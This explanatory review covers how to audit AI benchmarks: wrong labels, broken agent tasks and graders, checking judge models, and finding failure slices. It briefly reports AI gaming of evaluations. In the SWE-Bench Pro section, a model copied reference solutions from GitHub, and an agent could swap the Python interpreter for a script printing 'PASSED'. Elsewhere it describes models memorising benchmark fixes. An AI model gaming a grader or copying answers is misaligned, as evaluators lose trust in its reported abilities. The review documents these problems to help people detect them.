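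Land and Bikel applied the method to 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, some with factual answers and some asking which reply to a user is better. The method flagged 874 questions. Of these, 81% had a wrong answer key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% of those with a single best answer had a wrong key. In one question about business etiquette in Japan, the reply marked as better said that women are expected to lead meetings. Some errors came from answers copied unchecked from older benchmarks, and others from mechanical rules for deciding which reply was better.

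The verdicts came from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that read other models' arguments for and against each key. The 81% therefore shows that one strong model usually agrees with a method based on strong models' answers. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 barely changed the ranking, but strong models can share a mistake. The method also flagged six questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts had checked. Land and Bikel assumed that those keys were right and that the stronger models had chosen the same plausible wrong answer. They therefore describe the flagged questions as a queue for review and do not treat the models' answers as corrections.

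A simpler method ranks items by how often the ten strongest models disagree with the key. It did almost as well, with wrong keys in 91.5% of its top 200 items, and is a reasonable choice for a team that does not want to fit curves. Both methods need results from many models. With only seven models, the share of wrong keys in the curve method's top 100 fell from 98% to 71%.

Wrong answer keys can also reveal contamination, since a capable model is unlikely to match them unless it has seen them. Skywork-Reward V2, a model built to score replies, matched 78% of the flagged keys on the preference benchmarks, while similar models matched 38%. It may have trained on overlapping data, or its developers may have tuned it to these benchmarks, but we cannot tell which from its answers alone.

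### Errors and reasonable disagreement

A label is wrong if another answer is clearly better. If two answers are both defensible, replacing one with the other does not improve the test. Land and Bikel classify such questions as "subjective", and these questions become more common further down their list.

Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, used expert reviewers to separate the two. In their benchmark, a model has to pick the correct dictionary sense of a word in a given sentence. They flagged 363 of 4,917 items because at least six of eight versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disagreed with the label. Three lexicographers then chose a sense for each flagged item, without seeing each other's choices or knowing which sense was the existing label. But the screen highlighted the senses that earlier annotators or models had marked as plausible, which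 may have influenced their choices.

At least two of the three lexicographers agreed on 307 items, and on 211 of those they chose a different sense from the existing label. In a sentence about talks over "the past week", for example, the label meant a week that starts on a Sunday. All three chose the sense of any seven-day period, so the label was wrong. The researchers removed the other 56 items, 27 because at least two lexicographers said they could not give an answer and 29 because all three chose different senses.

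The lexicographers' agreement on these hard items was 0.54 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Part of the disagreement comes from the dictionary, which distinguishes several senses even of "however". When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, GPT-5.5's score on the corrected labels rose from 95.6% to 98.7%, so most of its errors on those labels involved very fine distinctions.

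Disagreement is a bigger problem when the labels are preferences. HH-RLHF is a dataset from Anthropic in which people marked the better of two replies from an AI assistant. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited the dataset's test split of 8,552 pairs. They had a language model predict which reply the person preferred, both with and without a similar labelled pair as an example. They then flagged the 450 pairs for which such examples changed the prediction most unusually.

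One judge model confirmed 191 errors. After the researchers added two judges from other companies, at least two of the three agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on 38. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 60% to 68% of pairs, mainly because some were stricter than others about calling a label wrong. An audit should report how many errors it finds under each rule: one judge, two of three, and all three. If qualified reviewers still disagree about an item, evaluators can accept more than one answer or remove the item from the test.

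### How much correction changes

Correcting wrong labels sometimes changes which model looks best and sometimes hardly matters. *Jais 3* (Jais Team, 2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, describes one of the larger audits. The team used three judge models to check 15 Arabic benchmark sets and removed the questions that all three flagged as flawed, which were 5.3% of the total. MedAraBench, a set of medical questions, lost the most. One answer key gave the number of NATO members as 15, although there are now 32.

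| Test set | Correction | Effect on scores | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Hard, images from ImageNet | New labels (32% of images had no correct one) | Best model: 64.3% to 65.3% | Top ten move by at most two places |
| HH-RLHF test split | Reversal or removal of 191 pairs | One model: 68.5% to 69.2% | Same order for four versions of the model |
| MedAraBench | Removal of 18% of questions | Average gain of 9.3 points | Essentially unchanged |
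| Word senses | Two rounds of expert correction | GPT-5.5: 85.4% to 95.6%; SANDWiCH: 86.6% to 85.2% | SANDWiCH drops from first to sixth of eleven |

The change on ImageNet-Hard is small, despite the test's many wrong labels, because two effects nearly cancel out. With the new labels, the best model gained credit for 26% of the images it had been marked wrong on, but lost credit for 13% of those it had been marked right on, because it had matched a label for something that was not in the picture. When Guo accepted both the old and new labels, the model's score rose by 8 points, because it no longer lost credit for matching wrong labels.

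For HH-RLHF, the change is only 0.7 points because the audit corrected just 2% of the pairs. The judge also flagged 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs. If that rate is right, the split contains roughly 1,600 bad labels, and the audit fixed about one in eight. The judges disagree too often for this to be a good estimate, but the small change does not show that the labels are sound.

The gains on MedAraBench were larger for stronger models, up to 14.3 points for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Removing 18.2% of the questions can raise a score that much only if the model's accuracy was about 78 points higher on the remaining questions than on the removed ones, so it must have matched the answer key on very few of the removed questions. We would expect this if the keys were wrong, but also if the judges rejected questions on which strong models share a mistake. Only a human check of the removed questions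 could tell which explanation is right.

The ranking changed on the word-sense benchmark because the label errors affected the systems' scores differently. SANDWiCH is a specialised system trained on labelled examples for this task, while GPT-5.5 is a general-purpose language model. Philippov and colleagues suggest that the specialised systems share many of the benchmark's remaining errors. When the researchers relabelled a standard training set and retrained three other specialised systems on it, those systems improved by several points.

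Their choice of items favours language models, as they acknowledge, because the lexicographers could only change labels that versions of GPT-5.5 had disputed. This bias may have widened the gap, but it did not cause the change of leader, since GPT-5.5 already led by 91.8% to 86.1% on labels that another team had corrected in 2022, before GPT-5.5 existed. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released after the flagging, gained 3.3 points from the lexicographers' corrections, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5.

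In the 2021 audit of ten test sets, correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models almost unchanged. But on the mislabelled images alone, the model that ranked first with the original labels fell to 29th with the corrected ones, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the labellers' systematic mistakes. Their method may have exaggerated the effect, because it favours models similar to the ResNet-50 they used to flag the images. Each corrected label was an alternative that this model had proposed and crowd workers had accepted. ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th place to second.

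### What a review of failures leaves in place

Most of these audits check only the items on which models disagree with the label. They miss cases where the model gives the same wrong answer as the label, because those answers are scored as correct. This is common on ImageNet, where a typical classifier in Guo's data matched the wrong label on 47% of the wrongly labelled images. A reviewer who checked only the images that all 66 classifiers missed would find just 21% of the wrong labels.

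Even where the method works well, it can miss many errors. In the audit by Land and Bikel, about 700 of the 874 flagged questions (81%) had problems, but so did about 550 of the roughly 18,000 unflagged questions (3%). The flagged questions therefore contained only a little more than half of the problems.

Reviewing only failures also biases the score upward, because it can find correct predictions that were marked wrong but not wrong predictions that were marked correct. The 8-point and 1-point gains on ImageNet-Hard show how large the difference can be.

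Evaluators can avoid this by also having people review a random sample of unflagged items. The reviewers should not know the existing label, the model's answer or which items were flagged. Judge models are a poor substitute for human reviewers. When Guo had two of them check random ImageNet images, they jointly identified 47% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, they found one of the 14 wrong labels that the human annotator had found.

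Suppose a method flags 900 of 10,000 items, and reviewers reject the label on 500 of them. The reviewers also check 300 random unflagged items and reject 9 labels, or 3%. At that rate, the 9,100 unflagged items would contain about 270 wrong labels, including the 9 already found. The 95% confidence interval for the 3% runs from about 1% to 5%, so the true number could be from about 100 to 450. Checking more unflagged items would narrow that range.

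## Checking the tasks and graders of benchmarks

An item in an image test set is a picture with a label. A task for an AI agent has more parts that can be wrong: the instructions, the environment (the computer system the agent works in) and the grader. A defect in any of them can cause a correct solution to fail or a wrong one to pass.

- **Instructions.** One task in BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics problems, asks for all genes whose activity differs significantly between groups of samples. The reference solution first discards two samples, which the instructions never mention. As Tu, Wang and colleagues report in *BENCHGUARD* (2026), expert reviewers missed this.
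- **Environment.** *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding task with a test that needs a program called SoftHSM. The environment lacks this program, so the test never runs, and the grader records a failure whatever the agent has done.
- **Grading.** In a tax task from LegalBench, a set of legal problems, the grader deletes decimal points before reading the answer. It therefore reads $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejects it, although the reference answer is $259,487. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, rescored the same answers from three models with the decimal point kept. The number accepted rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 83 and 87.

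### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench measures whether agents can fix real software, using tasks from open-source projects on GitHub. The agent gets an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The grader runs tests that the agent never sees. The project's developers wrote most of these tests to check their own fix, so a patch that solves the problem differently can fail them.

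OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that passed. According to *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the engineers flagged 61.1% of the tasks they reviewed for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear problem descriptions. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI estimates that the error rate in the cleaned version is 5–10%.

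OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. They found serious defects in 59.4% of the tasks:

- **Too narrow (35.5%):** the tests require one particular way of writing the fix. In a task from the Python tool pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The name comes from the original fix, and the issue never mentions it. A patch without a function of that name fails with an import error before the tests check what the patch does.
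- **Too wide (18.8%):** the tests check things the description leaves out. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original change fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.
- **Other defects (5.1%).**

That makes about 82 defective tasks, or 16% of all 500. The true share is probably higher, because the engineers did not check the other 362 tasks. But the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audited tasks were ones that a strong model often failed, and defects are more common among failures, just as wrong labels are in image sets. If all 82 tasks were unsolvable, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

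However, some models do pass defective tasks. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django software, requires an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not specify. The model wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was added in about version 4.1, so it was using what it had learned about later versions of Django.

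To look for more contamination, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task and 15 turns to get three other models to reproduce them. Given only a task's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the fix almost word for word. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code exactly, and GPT-5.2 produced an exact fix from a short hint. These examples show that the models had been trained on some of the solutions, but not how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized or how much this raised its score. Contamination is particularly damaging when tests are narrow, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that a capable programmer would fail.

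### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. It withdrew that recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two reviews of a benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. In one review, agents investigated each flagged task in its own environment and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. In one task, reported by The Decoder, the description specifies a single space but the hidden test requires two.

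A model can pass a task that the engineers listed as broken. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or 587, but the engineers left only 482 tasks off their list, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes, since for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, more engineers chose "low-coverage tests" as the main problem than chose any other. In other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement, remembered it or looked it up.

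Looking up answers was common. Dan and colleagues, who include members of the Scale AI team, found that one model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked access to GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks.

Their revised benchmark, released in October 2026, repairs 391 tasks and discards 89, together 66% of the original set. This is not the share of tasks with wrong verdicts. For 223 of the repaired tasks, they changed only grading files, for example to stop a script from running all of the project's tests. The most common repair to the instructions was adding a requirement that the tests already enforced.

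Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags from two automated audits. They rejected the flags on 45 of 200 tasks. The most common rejected flag was that the instructions gave away the solution. When an engineer rewrote instructions in response to a flag, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference solution had to solve the task from the new instructions. The rewrite counted only if the second engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

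Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, which is 87% of the original 731 even if we count every discarded task as a failure. Most of the failures that earlier models had on this benchmark may therefore be weak evidence of current models' limits. However, the original fixes were public before these models existed, so the models may have scored higher by remembering some of them.

### How Auto Benchmark Audit works

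Reviews by engineers are too expensive to repeat for every benchmark. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents Auto Benchmark Audit, a tool that uses a language model to review benchmarks instead. The tool has four steps.

1. **Collect the evidence.** An agent downloads the benchmark's code, data and, if available, its paper. It writes a script that puts every task into the same format, with the instructions, the reference answer and the locations of the tests and environment files.
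2. **Inspect each task.** An auditor, Claude Opus 4.7 in most of the study, opens one task's files and compares what the instructions say with what the tests require. In static mode, it reads only the task itself. In trajectory mode, it also reads records of agents' attempts and their test results.
3. **Rate the severity.** The auditor has to judge whether most of five experienced developers, given only the instructions, would produce a solution that the tests accept. It rates a clear task 0, however difficult the work is. A gap that a competent developer could fill with some effort gets 1 (minor). If the developers could hardly know what the task wants, it gets 2 (major).
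4. **Report the finding.** The report names the type of defect, cites the files that show it, explains how it could affect the score and suggests a fix.

An audit costs about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. Wang and colleagues ran the static mode on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. They found at least one major defect in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor defects in another 15.1%. The rate of major defects ranged from 13.2% in mathematics, where most answers are single numbers, to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

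### How accurate the audit is

Wang and colleagues compared their findings with defects that others had already identified. The table gives the audit's recall and precision against those known defects. A finding counts as a match only if it identifies the same root cause.

| Source of the known defects | Defects | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' fixes to Terminal-Bench 2 | 21 | 67% | 58% |
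| Experts' revisions to BIXBench | 24 | 63% | 50% |
| Defects confirmed by ScienceAgentBench's authors | 12 | 83% | 41% |

The precision figures are probably too low, because a real defect that nobody had listed counts as a false alarm. The best of the three comparisons is with the fixes to Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks for agents, because the maintainers made those fixes without seeing the audit. The 12 ScienceAgentBench defects came from BenchGuard, an earlier auditing tool by Tu and colleagues, so the list probably lacks defects that automated tools tend to miss.

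BenchGuard sends a model the instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment details in one call and has it search for contradictions. On 50 BIXBench tasks, the best single model found 13 of the 24 known defects, and five models together found 20, for less than $15. The five models also produced 383 findings for people to read, many of them duplicates.

A flag on a defective task should count as a success only if it identifies the right root cause. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* shows that counting any flag on such a task can overstate recall by up to 54 percentage points. Under the stricter rule, an agent based on GPT-5.4 found 35% to 60% of the defects that benchmark maintainers had acknowledged.

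To estimate precision directly, Wang and colleagues reviewed 56 of the static audit's 14,024 major findings (0.4%) by hand. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 73% runs from about 61% to 85%. The sample also included no findings from the medical or safety benchmarks, where the audit reported the most defects. In a separate review of 25 findings from the trajectory mode on SWE-bench Verified, precision was 92%.

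The results for some benchmarks look implausible. The audit rated 115 of 116 tasks in PrefCleanBench and 197 of 200 in BenchmarkCards as having major defects. All the tasks in a benchmark may share one flaw, or the collector may have assembled the files wrongly. A person should check a few of these tasks before anyone quotes these defect rates.

On other benchmarks, the audit seems to miss many faulty tasks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two judge models to look specifically for tests that reject correct solutions, and flagged far more tasks than the general audit did.

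| Who judged the tasks | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro (731 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineers, any serious defect | 82 of the 138 they checked | 249 of the 286 they checked |
| Auto Benchmark Audit, static mode, major defects | 21 | 85 |
| Two judge models, tests that are too strict | 117 | 258 |

Auto Benchmark Audit rated another 36 tasks in SWE-bench Verified as having minor defects, for a total of 57, so it must have rated at least 25 of the engineers' 82 defective tasks as clean. Its two modes also often disagree. On average, the static mode gave a major rating to only 53% of the tasks that the trajectory mode rated as major. The 25.7% suggests that defects are common, but it is not a reliable rate for any one benchmark and could be too high or too low overall.

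### How defects change scores

When Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. This is weak evidence that the tasks were defective, because removing any group of difficult tasks raises the average:

gain = f(A − a) / (1 − f)

Here f is the share of tasks removed, A is the original accuracy and a is the accuracy on the removed tasks. The gain is positive whenever a is lower than A, whatever the reason. For example, the 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged and 88% of the rest, or about 75% overall. Removing the flagged 23% would raise the average by 13 points even if all of those tasks were fair.

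Wang and colleagues also checked whether the trajectory mode simply flags the tasks that agents failed. It flagged many tasks that agents had passed as well, so its verdicts do not just duplicate the scores. But this does not change how removing tasks affects the scores.

Repairing the tasks and running the agents again is a better test. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found and fixed defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 means an identical order). Some of the rise could still come from clearer instructions that make a task easier.

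If only the grader is wrong, evaluators can avoid this problem by rescoring the old answers, as Xiao and Cai did with LegalBench. The tasks and answers stay the same, so any difference in scores comes from the grader.

### Graders that accept wrong answers

As with wrong labels, a review of failures misses graders that are too lenient. Xiao and Cai found one in WorkArena++, a benchmark of office tasks. The instructions allow at most one hour between two appointments, but the grader allows 24 hours. In another benchmark, an agent has to tell managers whether their equipment budgets are sufficient. The grader gave full credit to replies that stated the right totals but the wrong conclusion.

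Lenient graders may be more common than strict ones. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of the graders for 82 agent tasks, which confirmed defects in 27 by running outputs through them. Of the 158 findings that held up, 91 were about graders being too lenient and 29 were about graders being too strict. Aggarwal and Hu cite work on SWE-bench Verified in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the 30 best agents.

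Evaluators can find many of these defects by giving the grader outputs whose correct verdict they know. The grader should pass the reference solution and a correct solution written differently, and fail an empty output and an output with a single deliberate error. Dan and colleagues confirmed that, on all 642 tasks, the reference solution passes and an empty patch fails.

These checks assume that the agent cannot alter the grader. The original SWE-Bench Pro grader ran in the environment the agent had just used. An agent could replace the Python interpreter with a script that prints "PASSED" and get full marks without fixing anything. The new version copies the agent's patch into a clean environment and grades it there.

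### Checking a judge model

Many benchmarks use a judge model to grade free-text answers, and the automated audits above also depend on judge models. Before relying on one, evaluators need to measure its errors on cases with known answers. Aggarwal and Hu show how to do this with human labels and then with real execution.

They collected 187 tasks that human reviewers had found too strict. For comparison, they took 157 tasks that reviewers had cleared and at least 90% of the best agents had solved with different patches. They used 138 of the 344 tasks to develop the judges' prompt, then ran the finished prompt once on the other 206.

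A task counted as flagged only if both judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, flagged it. They agreed on 100 of the 112 tasks that were too strict (89%) and 4 of the 94 fair ones (4%). GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have caught 94% of the tasks that were too strict, but would also have wrongly flagged 18% of the fair ones. BenchGuard instead accepted a finding from any of five models. That makes sense when missing a defect is a serious problem and people will check every flag, but requiring agreement is better when nobody will check them.

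Simple agreement can be misleading. If 95% of cases are fine, a judge that never flags anything agrees with the human labels 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A judge that never flags anything gets a kappa of 0. The two judges in the study agreed on 91% of the 206 tasks, and chance would have produced about 50% agreement, so their kappa was 0.41 / 0.50, or 0.82. Their kappa was only 0.61 on the full set of 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The validation tasks were clear cases, but the full set also contains borderline ones, on which the judges are probably less accurate as well. Evaluators should therefore draw validation cases at random from the outputs the judge will evaluate, and have people label them without knowing the judge's verdicts.

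With both error rates known, evaluators can correct the share of cases that a judge flags:

true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (recall − false-flag rate)

For SWE-bench Verified, this gives (23.4 − 4.3) / (89.3 − 4.3), or 22.5%. The correction is small because the missed tasks and false flags nearly cancel out. The correction would matter more for GPT-6.1 Sol alone, which would flag about 18% of the tasks in a benchmark with no defects. The formula works only if the error rates are the same on the new cases as on the validation cases.

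For the **execution check**, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests that the judges had flagged. The loosened tests still had to reject the unfixed code and accept the reference solution. The researchers then regraded 2,186 patches whose only failures had been on the original tests for the fix, and 61% passed.

Looser tests will always let more patches through, so the researchers also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Only 29% of the failed patches passed these loosened tests. The 32-point gap between flagged and unflagged tests (95% confidence interval 14 to 50) supports the judges' flags. This evidence is not fully independent, because Claude Opus 5.5 was both a judge and the model that rewrote the tests.

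A wrong patch can pass a looser test. Five of the unflagged tasks accounted for most of the 29%, and the researchers read some of the newly passing patches for each. On four of the five, those patches fixed the reported problem but missed a closely related case that the original test had rightly covered. Counting every newly passing patch on the flagged tasks as correct would raise the best agents' scores by up to 12 points, but some of those patches are probably wrong too.

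## Finding groups of cases on which a model fails

After checking the labels and the grader, evaluators have a list of cases that the model really gets wrong. They learn little from any single case, since every model makes some mistakes. A failure mode, which is a pattern of failures with a shared cause, is more useful because developers can collect training data for it or keep the model away from such cases. People can look for these patterns by reading failures, and algorithms can do so by grouping similar cases. Patterns found by either method are hypotheses that still need to be tested.

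### Reading and sorting failures

In a manual error analysis, an evaluator draws a random sample of failures, writes down the apparent cause of each, merges the notes into categories and counts them. For a speech recogniser, the count might show background noise in 30% of the failures. That figure means little until the evaluator also counts how many correct cases have background noise. If it is 30% again, noise makes no difference. If it is 10%, and the model is wrong on 10% of all recordings, then

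error rate with noise = e·a / (e·a + (1 − e)·b) = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 25%

Here e is the overall error rate, a is the share of failures that have the feature, and b is the share of correct cases that have it. The same calculation gives an error rate of 8% without noise.

*Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) shows how examining only a model's failures can mislead. The study used a model that answers questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia paragraph. Asked who created the 2005 theme for Doctor Who, it picked John Debney, who arranged the 1996 version, instead of Murray Gold. Four of the ten experts in the study suspected that the model was easily distracted by other names, dates or numbers of the same type as the answer. The failures seemed to support this, since 192 of them (5.7%) fitted the description. But such distractors hardly made the questions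 harder. The model was right on 79% of all questions with a distractor in the paragraph, compared with 80% of all questions whose answer is a name, date or similar item, and 68% of questions in general.

To test whether distractors caused these errors, Wu and colleagues replaced the wrongly chosen words in those 192 paragraphs with a "#" and ran the model again. It gave the right answer in 48% of cases and a different wrong answer in 29%, nearly always another distractor. In the other 23%, it selected the same place in the text, including the "#". So distractors contribute to many of these failures, even though the model does not do especially badly on questions with distractors overall.

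Small samples are another problem. In ten papers that Wu and colleagues surveyed, researchers read between 50 and 200 failures, often less than 5% of the total. A cause behind 2% of failures has an 18% chance of not appearing in a sample of 85, about the average size. The categories can also be vague. When experts tried to reproduce one error type from its published description, their groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. Precise rules, such as "longer than 20 words" instead of "long", avoid this, but many features are hard to put into a rule.

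### What slice discovery looks for

Some weaknesses depend on features that nobody recorded. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) cites models that detect collapsed lungs on X-rays partly by the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. These models often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, including those not yet treated. Many X-ray datasets do not record drains, so evaluators cannot simply calculate accuracy for patients with and without drains.

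Slice discovery methods search for such groups automatically. A model underperforms on a slice S if

E[ ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 1 ] < E[ ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 0 ] − ε

X is an input, Y its label and h(X) the model's output. The function ℓ scores one output, for instance 1 if correct and 0 if not. S is 1 for cases in the slice and 0 for all others, and E is the expected value, the average over the whole population. In words, accuracy inside the slice is more than ε below accuracy outside it. The evaluator chooses ε, and Eyuboglu and colleagues used 10 percentage points.

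The definition refers to the population, so a few unlucky results in a test set do not make a slice. A useful slice must also be coherent, meaning that people can recognise its members by a shared feature. Without this condition, the best slice would be the set of all failures, which has an accuracy of zero but is uninformative.

### How Domino works

Domino needs a labelled dataset and the model's outputs on it, but no access to the model's internals. It has three steps.

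1. **Embed.** Domino converts each image into an embedding using CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP gives a picture and a text that describes it similar embeddings, which matters in the last step. For X-rays and brain recordings, the researchers used similar models trained on medical reports.
2. **Cluster.** Domino sorts the images into groups that are alike in content, in label and in the model's prediction. It assumes that each image i belongs to one of several slices Sⱼ, and that each slice has its own typical embedding z, its own mix of labels y and its own mix of predictions ŷ. It then adjusts these until the data are as probable as possible, by maximising Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ.
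3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in a slice and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. From a long list of phrases, it returns the one whose embedding best matches the remainder. For a slice of car photos, the subtraction removes what all cars share and leaves what is special about these ones.

The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with content. Suppose a photo of a car that the model missed lies equally close to two equally large clusters of cars. The model recognises 95% of the cars in the first cluster and 20% in the second. A miss is 16 times as likely in the second cluster (80% against 5%), so with γ = 1 the photo belongs there with a probability of 16/17, or 94%. With γ = 0, the probability is 50%. A high γ produces clusters with more uniform errors but less similar content.

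Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* describes a search for slices, or groups of cases, on which a standard ImageNet classifier fails. Two of the slices were photos taken inside cars and photos of racing cars. Whether these failures matter depends on how the classifier is used. A sports broadcaster needs to recognise racing cars, while a company that makes self-driving cars may not care about photos of car interiors.

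### How many known slices Domino recovers

Nobody has a full list of a real model's weaknesses, so it is hard to tell what a search has missed. Eyuboglu and colleagues got around this by creating weaknesses on purpose. They altered datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings, trained models on them, and kept 1,235 cases in which the model did at least 10 points worse on the intended slice. They used three kinds of alteration:

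- They made a type of example rare, at 1% to 10% of its class.
- They made the label correlate with some other feature, so that the model would rely on it.
- They gave 1% to 30% of a type of example wrong labels.

Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, 12 points more than earlier methods. It missed the rest even though they were large and had simple names. On photographs, its top description was the slice's exact name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice. Some of the models may have had other weaknesses that Domino found instead, which the experiment did not count. Still, an evaluator who runs Domino and finds nothing should not conclude that the model has no weaknesses, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn of a "false sense of security".

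For photographs with a planted correlation, a much simpler method did better than Domino's clustering: sorting the cases by label and prediction, for instance into false alarms and misses. This makes sense because if a model relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, most of the collapsed lungs it misses will be ones without a drain. Evaluators should look at these lists before running anything more complicated.

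### Explaining failures from inside the model

Domino's descriptions come from CLIP, not from the model under test, so they may name something the images share that is unrelated to the failures. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using concept bottleneck models. These models first estimate concepts that people can understand, such as a bird's size and wing colour, and then predict the class from those estimates alone. Anyone can overwrite a concept and see how the prediction changes.

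CB-SLICE starts with only the cases the model got wrong. It sets each concept to "absent" and to "present", measures how much the class probabilities change, and keeps the concepts with the largest effect for each class. It then clusters the failures by the model's estimates of these concepts. To explain each cluster, it overwrites concepts again and selects the ones that most affect whether a case belongs to that cluster.

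The researchers tested it on four datasets, each with two known weak groups. For each weak group, they took the cluster that matched it best and measured what share of the cluster's ten most typical images belonged to the group. Each score below is that share averaged over the two groups and five runs.

| Task | Known weak groups | CB-SLICE | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water bird | Land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.83 | 0.62 |
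| Man or woman | Blond men, women with heavy makeup | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Cat or dog | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Sum of two digits | Pairs of ones not coloured red, rare pairs of twos | 1.00 | 0.41 |

In one cluster, the model mistook land birds for water birds. CB-SLICE pointed to size. The model had wrongly estimated these birds to be "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. The water behind them seems a weaker explanation, since the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. In other clusters, the model estimated every important concept correctly but still chose the wrong class. This usually happened with combinations of concepts that were rare in training, so collecting more examples of them may help.

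These explanations apply only to concept bottleneck models, and developers need concept labels to train one. Like manual error analysis, CB-SLICE looks only at failures, so a cluster of medium-sized land birds does not show how often the model fails on such birds in general. To find that out, developers also need to compare the failures with the cases the model got right.

### Grouping language model tasks by which models fail them

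Similar wording is a poor guide to which tasks a language model fails for the same reason. For example, a word problem about trains and one about apples may require the same arithmetic. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) therefore groups tasks mainly by which models fail them.

Saban collected 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction-following, with results from 18 models. The analysis used the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed. It represented each task by its 18 pass/fail results and, with much less weight, an embedding of its text. Clustering these representations gave 25 groups, and GPT-5.4 named each group after reading five typical tasks. Most groups (87%) contain tasks from more than one benchmark, such as knowledge questions alongside coding exercises.

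The groups are not sharply separated. Their silhouette score is 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a high score means that items are much closer to their own group than to the next nearest one. Saban reports a score of −0.085 for shuffled data, but calculated it using the original groups instead of clustering the shuffled data again. Groups fitted to one dataset will almost always fit another one worse, so the lower score is weak evidence that the groups are real. More than half of the pass/fail entries were missing because 12 of the models had no results on three benchmarks. Saban filled the gaps with each model's average, which may make tasks from those benchmarks look more alike than they are.

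The better evidence comes from a test that left out one model at a time. Saban formed the groups using the other 17 models, tested the left-out model on a few tasks from across the groups, and ranked the groups by how badly it did. With 50 tasks, the rank correlation between this ranking and the one from all the tasks was 0.81, compared with 0.34 for 50 random tasks and 0.64 for 50 tasks spread evenly across benchmarks. With 100 tasks, the even spread did as well as FailureScope (0.76 and 0.74, respectively). FailureScope therefore helps mainly when testing is too expensive to run many tasks.

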